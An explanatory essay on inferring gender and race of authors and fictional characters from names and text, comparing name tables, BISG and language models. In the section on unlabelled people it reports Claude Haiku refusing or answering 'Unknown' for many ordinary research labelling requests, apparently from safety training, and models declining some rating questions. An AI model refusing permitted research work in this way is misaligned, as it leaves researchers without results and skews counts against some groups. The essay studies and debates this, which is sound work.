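A Leslie who teaches computer science has a 46% chance of being a woman. Software that ignored the field would label every such Leslie a woman and be wrong more than half the time.

The tables can also misrepresent the country's population. Data on first names and race used to be scarce, so some researchers took them from mortgage applications. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* finds that these records overrepresent white and Asian people and underrepresent Black and Hispanic people, probably because discrimination and poverty keep many people from applying. It corrects this by scaling each group to its size in the census. This corrects the proportions but cannot add the first names of people who never applied.

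Naming customs vary too. Andrea is a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. Chinese names often lose their gender in Roman letters. The character 伟 ("great") is common in men's names and 薇 (a kind of plant) in women's, but both become "Wei". This explains how the tools could get most Chinese scholars' race right and still misgender 43% of the women. According to *What's in a Name?*, Spanish names, by contrast, keep more of their gender information in English-language databases but are a weaker clue to where a person comes from. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin and ethnicity*, a test of a commercial tool, found that the tool identified most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names correctly, did poorly on Nepalese and Tanzanian ones, and failed on many Latin American ones. Latin Americans often share their names with people in Spain, which probably explains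 many of those failures.

Some authors' names contain no usable signal. Guariglia Migliore and colleagues cite a finding that 31% of author names in Web of Science, a large database of journal articles, consist of initials and a surname. They recover many of the first names by looking up these authors in another database. That doesn't help with novelists who chose initials to hide their gender from readers. Women had more reason to do this than men, so leaving out the unlabelled authors probably leaves out more women.

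Pseudonyms are worse, because they produce a confident wrong answer. Any table would label Mary Ann Evans, who published as George Eliot, a man. Larsen published stories in 1926 as "Allen Semi", which is her married name, Nella Imes, with each word spelled backwards. A tool would label her a man for those stories and a woman for *Quicksand*. Pseudonyms can also lead a tool to infer the wrong race. In 2015 *The Best American Poetry* included a poem by Yi-Fen Chou, the pseudonym of a white man named Michael Derrick Hudson.

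Race tools also use different categories, which researchers have to match by hand. The 2010 surname table has six groups, none of them Middle Eastern or North African, so software that copies its categories misclassifies everyone who identifies that way. Other tools return a country of origin, and one trained on Wikipedia has the categories "British", "Jewish" and "Muslim". To compare its labels with survey answers, a researcher has to decide which race "Muslim" corresponds to. Any error rate for race therefore partly reflects the researcher's choices. Barnes and colleagues kept only the tools whose categories fitted their own survey.

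### Whether better data would remove the errors

Lockhart, King and Munsch think that name tools are close to the limit of their accuracy, beyond which more reference data or cleverer modelling cannot improve them. Such a limit certainly exists. If the only evidence is the name, two people with the same name must get the same label, so the best possible tool still makes errors at a rate of

E = Σ P(*n*) × [1 − max P(*g* | *n*)]

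where the sum runs over all names, P(*n*) is the share of authors with the name, and max P(*g* | *n*) is the share of its largest group. A bigger table gives a more accurate estimate of the share of Leslies who are women. If the true share is 77%, a perfect table still leads to a wrong label for 23 of every 100.

Adding categories would not help the people these tools serve worst. If Genderize.io added "non-binary", it would almost never assign the label, because non-binary people are a minority among the holders of practically every name. Black people named Smith are also a minority among Smiths, so tools that infer race tend to mislabel them, even though "Black" has always been one of the categories.

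It is less clear that existing tools have reached the limit. *What's in a Name?* calls the race tools' results similar, but they range from 47% to 86%, which suggests that the choice of tool, or the way of matching categories, still makes a large difference. The limit also applies only when no information besides the name is available. Library records often include an author's year of birth, which would settle the gender of most authors named Leslie. An author's country would do the same for most authors named Andrea, and Chinese characters would distinguish the two kinds of Wei. A language model that recognises the individual author also uses more than the name.

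Barnes and colleagues show how much evidence beyond names can add. They accepted a name tool's label only when its confidence was high. For everyone else, they used the gender and race that student assistants had perceived from photographs on university websites. The combined labels matched professors' survey answers for 794 of 811 people on gender (98%) and 733 of 797 on race (92%). Only 15% of the professors replied to the survey, and 84% of respondents were from the field's larger racial groups, so the 92% is weak evidence of the labels' accuracy for Black or Native American professors.

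Name tools were worse at inferring gender from East Asian names, so Barnes and colleagues required 85% confidence for those names and 75% for the rest. This worked because they had photographs to fall back on. Without a fallback, a high threshold replaces wrong labels with missing ones. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, which compares Gender API, NamSor and genderize.io, found that thresholds reduced misclassification among labelled names but left so many others unlabelled that the total error rate rose. The people left unlabelled were disproportionately from Asian countries.

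Guariglia Migliore and colleagues also use a threshold, but to make the software about equally accurate for men and women. They check a sample of researchers by hand and set the cut-off accordingly. The software still makes errors, but they are less skewed toward misclassifying one gender as the other, which matters a lot when estimating the share of women in a field. The method assumes that everyone is a man or a woman, as its designers acknowledge.

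### When a label from a name is good enough

Lockhart, King and Munsch recommend five principles for using these tools responsibly, and *What's in a Name?* describes three of them:

- Refuse to infer identity from names where doing so isn't justified.
- Use expert knowledge to fit the method to the people under study.
- Prefer estimates for groups to labels for individuals.

The calculation for Leslies in computer science fits the method to the population. The arithmetic also explains the preference for group estimates. If a table is accurate for the authors in question, a researcher with 100 Leslies can report that about 77 are women and be roughly right, but cannot tell from the name which ones they are.

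The best argument for the tools is that asking people is often impossible. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* says that self-identification is more accurate and more ethical, but concludes that large studies of historical publications cannot avoid automated methods. Many of the authors are dead, and the living ones may number in the millions. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* infers gender and origin from names to describe whole research communities, but warns that the results don't recover anyone's gender identity, legal nationality or self-identified ethnicity.

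When the question is how reviewers treat authors, the relevant identity is the one reviewers perceive, and a name may be better evidence of it than the author's own answer. By that measure, George Eliot would count as a man, at least until her readers found out who she was. A table of names is still only a rough guide to what reviewers think. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany, so reviewers in Milan and Berlin will form different impressions of an author with that name.

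Critics object that the tools harm people even when the totals are right. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) questions both the validity and the ethics of linking names to identities in language technology. Three of its authors are trans and have names that popular tools probably cannot interpret. A two-gender tool will mislabel a non-binary scholar in every dataset, which is hard to describe as random error. Defenders can reply that a study which publishes only totals doesn't publicly label anyone as a man or a woman. But those totals still count no one as non-binary, so a funder who relied on them would conclude that a field had no non-binary scholars.

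Careful use of these labels is therefore easiest to justify when researchers want a percentage, know the population well, and can check a sample by asking people. Library catalogues and recommendation programs rarely meet these conditions, because they label individual authors. A reader who used labels from the surname table to filter a catalogue for Black novelists would not find *Passing*.

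## Language models as labellers of authors

The surname table labels Nella Larsen white because nearly everyone else called Larsen is white. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, is more likely to label her correctly, because that text probably included accounts of her life. It can also label writers whom nobody has written about, because its training text paired many other people's names with clues about who they were. A model can therefore either infer a label from an author's name or recall what others have written about the author.

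Inferring an author's identity fails for much the same people as a name table does. Recall fails for obscure writers and can repeat mistakes in the model's sources. For example, a model whose only source on Larsen was the 1929 review would reverse the races of her parents. The answer is usually one word, so it does not show whether the model inferred or recalled it.

Models also seem to recall some groups of authors better than others. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models to name the writers of thousands of quotations. The models did better with famous authors. But even among authors of similar fame, measured by the number of Google results for their names, they more often identified white authors, and white men in particular. The test did not cover authors' identities, but a model that cannot connect a writer with her words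 probably has less to go on when answering questions about hers.

### How the prompt fixes the categories

A name table comes with its own categories, while a language model takes them from the prompt. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) used prompts that gave a person's name and location and ended with a list of permitted answers. The list was racial for American voters. With different lists, the same models sorted Lebanese voters by religious sect and Indian landowners by caste. The Massachusetts library that lacked a Bengali category could easily add one to such a list, but it would have to check for itself how often the label was right.

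Small changes of wording matter too. On 300 Florida voters, six versions of Dasanaike's prompt produced accuracies from 75.7% to 81.3%.

Researchers have chosen different rules for handling answers that fall outside the list. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) prompted models to label American voters as "White", "Black", "Hispanic", "Asian" or "Other", but the test sample contained only people from the first four groups, so "Other" always counted as an error. This is a fair way to score answers about those voters, but it doesn't measure how well the models would recognise someone who belonged in "Other".

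Berman and colleagues needed the race and gender of the people they quoted, and took both from Wikidata where they could. For everyone else, they asked two language models multiple-choice questions. They dropped authors on whom the models disagreed and those whom either model called "Other", then kept only four races and two genders. A hand check of 200 authors found that 1% had a wrong label, but it covered only authors who remained after these exclusions.

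Toro Isaza and Kopp (2025), in *The Literary Canons of Large-Language Models*, collected free-text answers from models and used a program to search them for identity terms. The program counted "Nigerian" as Black and "Japanese" as Asian. It also counted "African" as Black, so it would label a white South African novelist Black, as the 2020 census could. Its list for Native Americans included "Indian American". Toro Isaza and Kopp corrected odd-looking results by hand, which presumably caught some of these errors.

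If a model described Larsen as the daughter of a Danish mother and an Afro-Caribbean father, the word list would label her only as Black, because it has no entry for "Danish". The detail would be lost in the labelling rather than in the model's answer.

### Inferring race from a name

Dasanaike sampled 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. Each sample had 2,500 voters from each of four groups. The table shows the share of Florida voters each method labelled correctly. BISG is the surname-and-address method.

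| Voter's own answer | Gemini 3 Flash (name and county) | BISG (surname and county) | BISG with first and middle names |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Black | 81.7% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 48.5% | 60.4% |
| All | 83.8% | 68.2% | 78.0% |

The summary of the January paper compares scores of 84.7% and 68.2%, which exaggerates the gap. The 84.7% comes from a subsample of 300 voters, on whom plain BISG scored 79.8%. On the full Florida sample Gemini scored 83.8%, and the October paper adds a fairer comparison with a version of BISG that also uses the whole name. Gemini leads that version by about six points, with nearly all of the lead coming from Black and Asian voters.

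There is good evidence that the models were inferring rather than recalling memorised voter lists. North Carolina puts its list online, but Dasanaike found that the models' advantage also held in Alabama and South Carolina, whose lists nobody posts publicly, for people who registered after the models' training ended, and for invented names. The voters were also mostly private people, about whom there was little else to recall.

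Results varied a lot between models. Dasanaike tried 35 in four states, and 30 beat plain BISG in every state, but at their lowest reasoning settings only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the full-name version in every state. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 mini labelled 73% of voters correctly with reasoning switched off. With reasoning set high, it labelled 91% of them white and was correct for 33%.

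BISG's errors depend on how rich a neighbourhood is. In North Carolina it misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas and over 65% in the richest, because it treats living among white people as evidence of being white. The January paper found no statistically significant link of this kind for Gemini. The improvement was smaller in the October analysis, which adds Alabama and South Carolina. Language models nearly halved the link for Black voters, did not reduce it for Hispanic voters and made little difference for Asian voters.

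Without the county, Gemini's accuracy in Florida fell by only one point, to 82.8%. This may be the more useful finding for authors, since books seldom say where their authors live. With the surname alone, accuracy fell to 69.7%, so an author who publishes under initials would be much harder to label.

Outside the United States, the models did well only where names differ between groups. Gemini identified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters in Lebanon but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics. It also distinguished members of India's Scheduled Castes from members of its Scheduled Tribes with 99.2% accuracy, but the people in that test were elected politicians. Gemini may have recalled some of the answers from public sources, which list each politician's seat and the group it is reserved for.

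*Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) describes using GPT-4o mini to infer authors' gender from their names, with 1,000 names per year taken from the records of Japan's national library. For the twentieth century, the share labelled as men ranged from 66% in 1998 to 92% in 1944. Most of the authors were too obscure to look up, so the researchers tested the model on general lists of Japanese names instead. It did well, but a general list is a poor test for writers, some of whom use pen names.

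### The people a model leaves unlabelled

A model can also decline to answer, and accuracy figures often leave those cases out. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tracked them in *Who Gets Counted?*, which tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small model that runs on a laptop, all released in 2024 or 2025. Newer models may decline more or less often.

The researchers' prompt offered the labels "White", "Black", "Hispanic", "Asian", "Middle Eastern", "South Asian" and "Unknown". They later merged "South Asian" into "Asian", and treated "Middle Eastern" as no label because their voter file had no such group. They used the same prompt for everyone, so it described 19,998 North Carolina voters as academic authors.

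Haiku was right for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, more than any other tool, but mostly because it skipped the hard names. It labelled only 50.5% of the sample, so it gave the right answer for about 45% of all the voters. The best of the traditional tools was pyethnicity, a program trained on voter files to recognise patterns of letters in names. It was right for 90.0% of the voters Haiku had labelled, and for 94.1% when it labelled only the half of the sample it was surest about.

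| Voter's own answer | Labelled by Haiku | Right, of those labelled | Right, of all voters | pyethnicity: right, of all voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32.5% | 93.9% | 30.5% | 87.7% |
| Black | 25.0% | 67.2% | 16.8% | 64.1% |
| Hispanic | 81.8% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| Asian | 70.6% | 88.9% | 62.8% | 76.5% |

Haiku left three quarters of Black voters and two thirds of white voters without a label, but fewer than a fifth of Hispanic voters. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so a model that labels only people with distinctive names would produce roughly this pattern. Haiku was also more likely to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, perhaps because distinctive first names are more common among younger people.

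Uncertainty does not explain all of the missing labels. Haiku answered "Unknown" for 29% of the sample and refused to answer for 21%. When Pipal and colleagues added the voter's county, which makes race easier to guess, the share that Haiku labelled fell from 54% to 31%. They suggest that the county made the request look more like a question about an identifiable person, which safety training may have taught the model to avoid. In a trial on 200 voters, Haiku left 99% unlabelled when asked for "ethnic or cultural background". Telling the model that the labels were for academic research raised the labelled share from 50% to 82%, but accuracy among the labelled voters fell from 80% to 61%.

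Of the two thousand voters who had given some other answer, 60% had chosen "Other", 26% were American Indian and 14% were multiracial. Pipal and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures because none of the tools could label them correctly. Haiku left 65% of them unlabelled and assigned the rest to the four groups. A tool that used only surnames labelled nearly all of them, 71% of those as white. Many of North Carolina's Lumbee people are named Locklear, and a model could well have learned that association, but the prompt did not offer American Indian as a label.

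Gender was even harder to infer from Chinese names written in Roman letters. Pipal and colleagues took 10,000 given names from a dataset of about 30 million Chinese shareholders, deliberately including many used by both men and women. Haiku labelled 8.2% of the names and Gemini 28.4%, while genderize.io, a popular name-table service, labelled 79.3%. Haiku's labels matched the name's majority gender 85.1% of the time and genderize.io's 70.4%, but on the 735 names that both labelled, each matched 85.4% of the time. Always choosing the majority gender would have been right for only about 80% of the people with these names. Rewording the question made Haiku label every name in a trial of 200, but with only 55% accuracy, little better than chance.

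The third test is the closest to labelling authors. It compared automated labels for 300 people cited in political science journals with a research assistant's judgement of their race and gender, based on public profiles. On race, Haiku's labels matched the assistant's for 89.5% of the authors both had labelled, Gemini's for 88.7%, and a surname table's for 80.3%. The figure for pyethnicity, which had done so well on American voters, was only 71.0% on this more international group.

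But the sample had a larger share of hard cases than cited authors in general. Once Pipal and colleagues weighted it to correct for this, Haiku and the surname table were about equally accurate, and each labelled about two thirds of the authors. Every tool's gender labels matched the assistant's at least 97% of the time. The models also labelled a few dozen people whom genderize.io could not.

### Recalling what others have written

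Toro Isaza and Kopp studied novelists, for whom recall matters more. They collected about 1,300 authors by having four models recommend books, then asked the models for each author's gender, race or ethnicity, and nationality. They compared the answers with their own labels, which they based on Wikipedia, authors' websites and interviews.

The three larger models gave the right gender for 97% to 99% of authors. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was correct for 91%. It was correct for 95% of the men but only 85% of the women, because it often replied that it had no information about a woman. Only eleven authors were non-binary. Two models got all eleven right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got three wrong. The models gave a correct nationality for 87% to 98% of authors.

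The models identified 92% to 99% of the Black authors as Black, whereas name-based tools misclassified Black scholars more than half the time. But the test included only authors the models had themselves recommended. The results show that models are accurate about authors they readily mention, which is no reason to expect the same accuracy for the obscure novelists on a publisher's backlist.

The models did by far the worst on white authors, identifying only 22% to 62% of them as white, depending on the model. They seldom gave a wrong answer for the rest. Asked about race, a model would often reply only that the author was British or American. Biographies and interviews seldom mention that an author is white, an omission Parkinson also found at Bradford.

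When Toro Isaza and Kopp made their own labels, they also had to decide how to label authors who don't state their race. They recorded an author as white if the author claimed no other identity and appeared "white passing". They call this rule problematic, but thought that leaving most white authors without a label would be worse. Applied to the characters in *Passing*, the rule would label Clare Kendry white, as her husband does.

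### Whether "Unknown" protects people or erases them

There is a good case for letting models decline to guess an author's race. A guess can be wrong and unwelcome, and the person it describes usually cannot see it. *DAIQ* (2025), a study of models that guess users' traits from their questions, warns that once a model has stated such a guess, other software may store it in a profile that the user cannot inspect or correct. The same could happen to an author whose guessed race ended up in a library's catalogue. Librarians deleted gender from authority records for similar reasons. Human labellers decline too, as when the assistant who looked up the 300 political scientists could not determine the race of 63 of them.

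But an unlabelled author disappears from any list or count that uses the labels. If authors were like North Carolina's voters, a reader who filtered a catalogue by Haiku's answers would find about one in six of its Black authors, and could not tell the rest from authors who had never been considered. If the purpose were privacy, it is hard to see why Hispanic people should get so much less of it than Black people. Pipal and colleagues could not establish how much of the pattern came from uncertainty and how much from safety training.

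Declining to label people also protects them less than it seems to. A researcher who gets no answer can use another tool, as Pipal and colleagues did in pipelines that filled Haiku's gaps with pyethnicity's labels. The gaps are also evidence of race, since Black voters made up 28% of the four main groups in the sample but 42% of the voters Haiku left unlabelled. When Pipal and colleagues combined BISG's estimates with Haiku's responses, treating each kind of non-answer as a clue, the result was more accurate than BISG alone.

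Whether a model should answer "Unknown" seems to depend on its evidence. If a writer has spoken publicly about being Black or gay, "Unknown" withholds something the writer chose to say, and a model that can cite the interview has good reason to give the label. For a private person with an ambiguous name, a label would be a guess. Current practice often comes close to the reverse, because a prompt that supplies only a name and a list of categories gives the model no way to cite evidence. Asking for a source with each label would help, as would recording "refused", "not enough evidence" and "none of these categories" as separate answers.

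### Imitating a group instead of labelling it

Language models can also flatten groups by imitating them. Some companies and researchers have models answer surveys as, say, a Black woman, to save the cost of finding real respondents. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such answers with those of 3,200 people. The study covered 16 identities and four models run in 2023, so the size of the effects may have changed since.

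Nearly every model gave less varied answers than real members of the group did. Asked what it is like to be non-binary, for example, models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, while one human participant said he used both "he" and "they". Making the models' output more random did not close the gap before GPT-4's answers became incoherent. In many cases the answers were also closer to what outsiders thought members of the group would say than to what members said. For example, GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, attributed its views on immigration to being unable to see pictures of the border.

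Wang and colleagues trace both problems to training. Models learn to produce the most likely text, which favours the typical answer over the full range of answers. Text that mentions an identity is also often written about the group by outsiders.

Imitation reverses labelling by starting from a category and producing a person. A label omits the details of a life, but a model prompted to write as a Black woman novelist of the 1920s has to invent some, and it would probably not give her a Danish mother. Making labels more accurate does not stop them from flattening people, whereas an imitator could in principle produce as much variety as exists among the people it stands in for.

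Wang and colleagues found that giving the model a name instead of an identity category was a partial remedy. Models told to answer as "Darnell Pierre" often gave answers closer to those of Black men than models told to answer as a Black man did. The researchers think this is because names, unlike category labels, tend to appear beside text written by the people they refer to.

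## Labelling characters from the text of a story

A program that labels characters has only the story itself to work from. Most tools go through much the same steps, and this invented passage contains a difficulty for each of them:

> Dr. Vance reached the boarding house after dark. Mrs. Odell looked at the doctor's brown hands and told him the rooms were full. Her daughter thought the stranger was only sunburnt. In the kitchen, the cook went on peeling potatoes. Twenty years earlier, in another town, Clara Vance had cut off her hair and caught a train.

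Most readers will conclude that Clara Vance became Dr. Vance and now lives as a man. The doctor may also be trying to pass as white, which would explain why Mrs. Odell and her daughter disagree. Suppose, too, that Vance's sister narrates some later chapters and always calls the doctor "she".

### Finding and linking mentions

A program first has to find every mention of a person. The passage has ten, and only three are names. The others are phrases such as "the stranger" and pronouns such as "him". Bourgois and Poibeau (2025), in *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, annotated three complete French novels and found that names made up 13% of the mentions and pronouns 75%. A program that searched only for names would miss most of the information about a novel's characters. Software does this step well, and theirs scored about 95 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false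 mentions.

The program must then identify which mentions refer to the same person, a task called coreference resolution. BookNLP, a program for analysing English fiction, does both steps, and Bourgois and Poibeau built a similar one for French. Their program compares each pronoun with up to 30 earlier mentions, and each name or noun phrase with up to 300. It uses the words themselves, the distance between the mentions, and features such as gender to estimate the probability that each pair refers to the same person. It links the mention to the most likely candidate, or starts a new character if no probability reaches 50%.

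Linking "him" to "the doctor" is easy, but linking Clara Vance to Dr. Vance is much harder, because the surnames match while the genders differ, and in most novels that means two different people. The assumption that everyone keeps one gender can therefore affect the result before the program has labelled anyone's gender. If the program treats them as two people, it counts five characters instead of four, and three women instead of two. Neither label would look wrong to someone checking it, but the results would list a man who arrives at a boarding house and a woman who catches a train, and would omit that they are one character who changed.

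The distance between the two scenes makes the link even harder. In the French novels, 95% of pronouns came within seven mentions of the previous reference to the same person, but for 1% of names and noun phrases the gap was more than 1,700 mentions. Earlier studies had consistently found that linking gets worse as texts get longer. Few complete novels are available for training and testing, partly because linking the mentions in a novel of about 100,000 words by hand takes about 40 hours, even when software has already found them.

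### From pronouns and descriptions to one label

Programs usually infer a character's gender from pronouns, titles and family words. In the passage, "Mrs." and "daughter" indicate gender, "Dr." does not, and nothing indicates the cook's. If the program has linked the two Vances, it finds one "him" and one "her". One simple rule is to choose the gender of the majority of a character's pronouns over the whole book. If the main narrator calls Vance "he" 900 times and the sister says "she" 300 times, the label is "man". If the sister narrated most of the book, the label would probably be "woman", even though Vance's life would be the same.

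To test gender labelling, Bourgois and Poibeau used each character's gender as a reader knows it at the end of the book, and left out characters whose gender was uncertain. Leaving them out gives a clean test, but it removes the characters most likely to cause errors. Using the gender known at the end also means that a character whose gender is revealed in the last chapter has that label from page one.

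A labeller usually has to infer a character's race, age or disability from description. Mrs. Odell sees brown hands, which could belong to a Black, Latino or South Asian doctor, and her daughter sees a tan. Which view is recorded may depend on grammar. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) built a tool that collects descriptions of people's bodies from novels, keeping only phrases that join a body part to a describing word. It would store "brown hands" and skip "only sunburnt", so the data would contain Mrs. Odell's view and not her daughter's.

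A language model can take both women's views into account, but it may add its own associations. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which nineteen models labelled pairs of short texts that differed only in a person's name, one typical of a minority and the other of white people. The 39 labelling tasks included employability and personality. The labels reproduced racial stereotypes, so giving Dr. Vance a different name could change the character's other labels too.

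In the last step, the program stores one label for each of a character's traits, to cover the whole book. Vance is labelled a man, and the race label depends on whose view the program followed, as Clare Kendry's would in *Passing*. A search for novels with transgender characters would miss the book, because no step recorded a change. The cook has no labels and is left out of every count.

### Gender in "neutral" descriptions

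Some designers of software that describes pictures or people recommend leaving out identity labels and describing only what is visible, such as short hair or a defined jawline. Wan and colleagues tested whether such phrases are neutral. They collected 316 physical descriptions: 170 from language models, 50 from people and 96 from six popular novels, including the first *Harry Potter* and *Twilight* books. They then asked 304 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each feature. Each participant rated a given phrase for only one gender, which discouraged direct comparison.

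Of the phrases, 53% had a significantly stronger association with one gender than with the others. Raters agreed most about women and least about non-binary people. Among the phrases that people had supplied, those that raters thought likely for a woman tended to be unlikely for a man (a correlation of −0.61). Phrases from novels, which are a better guide to fiction, divided men from women less sharply, with a slightly positive correlation of 0.27. Part of the difference probably comes from the method, since people supplied their phrases after seeing a picture and being asked which features made them associate the person with a gender.

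Wan and colleagues also put the question to 16 language models. The ratings from the best, Claude Opus 4.6, had a correlation of 0.67 with the average human rating. The models avoided the ends of the scale. Some declined to answer, mostly when asked about non-binary people, and Wan and colleagues regard this unevenness as a bias. One reply, that non-binary people "can have any eye shape, just like anyone else", is true but does not answer the question, which was about what people tend to say.

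They then trained a model to predict the human ratings and applied it to LitBank, a collection of 100 works of English-language fiction from before 1923. Descriptions of male characters leaned towards men and those of female characters towards women, by about the same amount. Male authors described men in slightly less feminine terms than female authors did, with average ratings of 4.06 and 4.22 on a seven-point scale of association with women. The ratings reflect what Americans associate with each gender now, and Victorian readers may have interpreted some descriptions differently, such as a man having delicate hands.

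The study gives good evidence that removing "he" and "she" from a description does not remove gender from it. It gives much weaker support for guessing a particular character's gender, because a tendency across thousands of phrases can easily be wrong in an individual case.

### What "correct" can mean for an invented person

A labeller cannot ask a character how they identify, as they might ask an author, and the other sources they can use may conflict. Narrators can be mistaken or lie, and characters disagree about one another. Writers sometimes add facts later. In 2007, J. K. Rowling said that Dumbledore, the headmaster in the *Harry Potter* books, was gay, which the novels never state. Someone who treats the writer as the authority would label him gay, while someone who goes by the text alone might leave his sexuality blank.

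Researchers therefore usually test whether readers who work separately from the same instructions give the same label. Agreement cannot prove that a label is true, but it does show that other people can reach it from the text. Because two readers will sometimes agree by luck, researchers often report a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two readers check 100 characters for disability. Each marks five as disabled, but only two characters are marked by both. They agree on 94 characters, the two they both marked and the 92 neither marked. By chance they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, so kappa is only (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. When a trait is rare, a high percentage of agreement can therefore be weak evidence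 that readers label it consistently.

Agreement also depends on the instructions. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), a study from the language-learning company Duolingo, labelled short sentences by what they imply about the speaker. "My wife is smart" counted as evidence that the speaker is an adult but not that the speaker is male. The team rewrote its instructions, had annotators label a sample again, and compared the old and new labels. For gender, kappa was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The sample deliberately included many disputed sentences, which exaggerates the disagreement. Grammar may explain some of the difference between languages. A French woman who says that she is vegetarian uses the feminine word "végétarienne", but the English word doesn't mark gender, so annotators have to guess or decline to label it.

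Readers can also agree because they share an assumption. Ten readers might all picture the cook as a woman when nothing in the passage indicates the cook's gender. If half of them think Vance is passing as white and half do not, the split is probably a better record of the story than either label.

### A test on Character.AI

Labelling is easier when the writer states a character's traits. On Character.AI, users write profiles of characters for other people to chat with. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,468 of these profiles and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 extract each character's age, gender, sexuality and race or ethnicity. They told it to leave a trait blank if the profile gave no evidence, and not to infer race from a name alone. They then compared its labels with those people gave for 149 profiles.

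| Trait | Correct when the profile gave the trait | Correctly left blank when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 100% |
| Gender | 93.0% | 95.2% |
| Sexuality | 100% | 97.8% |
| Race or ethnicity | 88.2% | 97.0% |

These are good results, especially the blanks, since a model that invented races for characters whose profiles gave none would badly distort a count. But the percentages imply that only 17 of the 149 profiles gave a race and only 11 a sexuality, so the 88.2% is 15 of 17 characters. A model that left race blank for everyone would have been right for 132 of the 149. The test also gives little evidence about novels, where a program has to piece a character together from thousands of scattered mentions.

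Even when blanks are correct, counting only the labelled characters can mislead. Among the most popular profiles, 12% stated a sexuality, and of those, 36% had a gay character and 24% a straight one. Writers seldom mention that a character is straight, just as biographies seldom mention that an author is white, so these figures don't show that gay characters outnumber straight ones on the site. Kieserman and colleagues chose not to analyse race and sexuality further because so few profiles included them.

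### Tools that keep a person involved

Newer tools have a person check the steps where programs go wrong. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) presents a free package that uses a language model to label characters' personalities, though the same procedure would work for identity. The package splits a book into short sections, and the model lists what each character does in each one and what traits those actions suggest. The model then looks for names that may belong to the same character, and the researcher can correct its list.

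In a test on *Pride and Prejudice*, the system proposed merging "Miss Bennet" with "Jane Bennet". The novel has five Bennet sisters, so the merge could have been wrong, but a check showed that all three entries for "Miss Bennet" were about Jane. A researcher shown a proposal to merge "Clara Vance" with "Dr. Vance" would at least have to decide whether they were the same person. The stored entries also keep their section numbers, so merging the names need not erase the change from one to the other.

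Finally, the researcher grades a random sample of the labels. Of 100 from the script of *The Simpsons Movie*, Rosenbusch judged 95 correct, four questionable and one incorrect. This check does not count the labels that the model missed, which can be many. Splitting *Pride and Prejudice* into short sections produced 1,981 entries, while splitting it by chapter produced 578, with similar accuracy. Someone looking for the only mention of a minor character's disability would have reason to choose the short sections.

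### Literary critics and large counts

Many literary scholars object more to the categories than to the errors. Mandell (2019), in *Gender and Cultural Analytics*, criticises studies that sort texts into "male" and "female" as if the words named simple facts. Most of Mandell's examples concern authors, but the argument applies to characters too. In one example, Matthew Jockers's program identified the gender of novelists correctly 80% of the time and the genre of novels 67% of the time. Jockers called gender a strong signal. Mandell replies that there were two genders and eleven genres, so the program was only 1.6 times as accurate as chance on gender but about eight times as accurate on genre.

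That comparison is not quite fair, because with two equal groups no program can do more than twice as well as chance. If the groups were all the same size, the program closed 60% of the gap between chance and a perfect score on gender and 64% on genre, so the two signals are about equally strong.

Mandell's other evidence is more persuasive. Jan Rybicki tried to identify the gender of anonymous novelists with Jockers's list of words typical of each gender, but the list did not work on a different set of books. He had to make a new one and leave out some authors who spoiled the results. Rybicki also ran a test for Mandell in which Mary Wollstonecraft's essays resembled Samuel Johnson's and her novels resembled William Godwin's. Apparently the program was detecting genre as much as gender. A character labeller that learned "feminine" words from sentimental novels might likewise label the heroine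 of an adventure story as male.

Mandell suggests that scholars keep counting but use finer categories, such as "women writing as men". An equivalent for Vance might be "lives as a man, called 'she' by a sister". Categories this specific would preserve much more of the story, but most would have too few characters to compare.

In *The Queer Gap in Cultural Analytics*, Chang (2023) points out that computational studies of culture have mostly neglected queer culture. Chang defends the use of categories but criticizes a "box-ticking approach" that assigns people or texts to fixed groups by matching them to a list of criteria. Chang would begin with a question about queer culture and the scholarship on it, then choose what to count. A researcher would ask what makes a character gay and how readers come to know it, rather than whether the character is gay. The answer may depend on the edition,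 since the uncensored text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* differs significantly from the version that a magazine printed in 1890.

Chang also wants predictions that other people can examine and contest. A bare label does not allow this, but a label stored with the sentences it was based on would come closer. The weakness of starting from existing scholarship is that it leads to works that scholars already recognise as queer. A crude search for gay characters in thousands of forgotten novels would make many mistakes, but it might find characters that nobody has written about.

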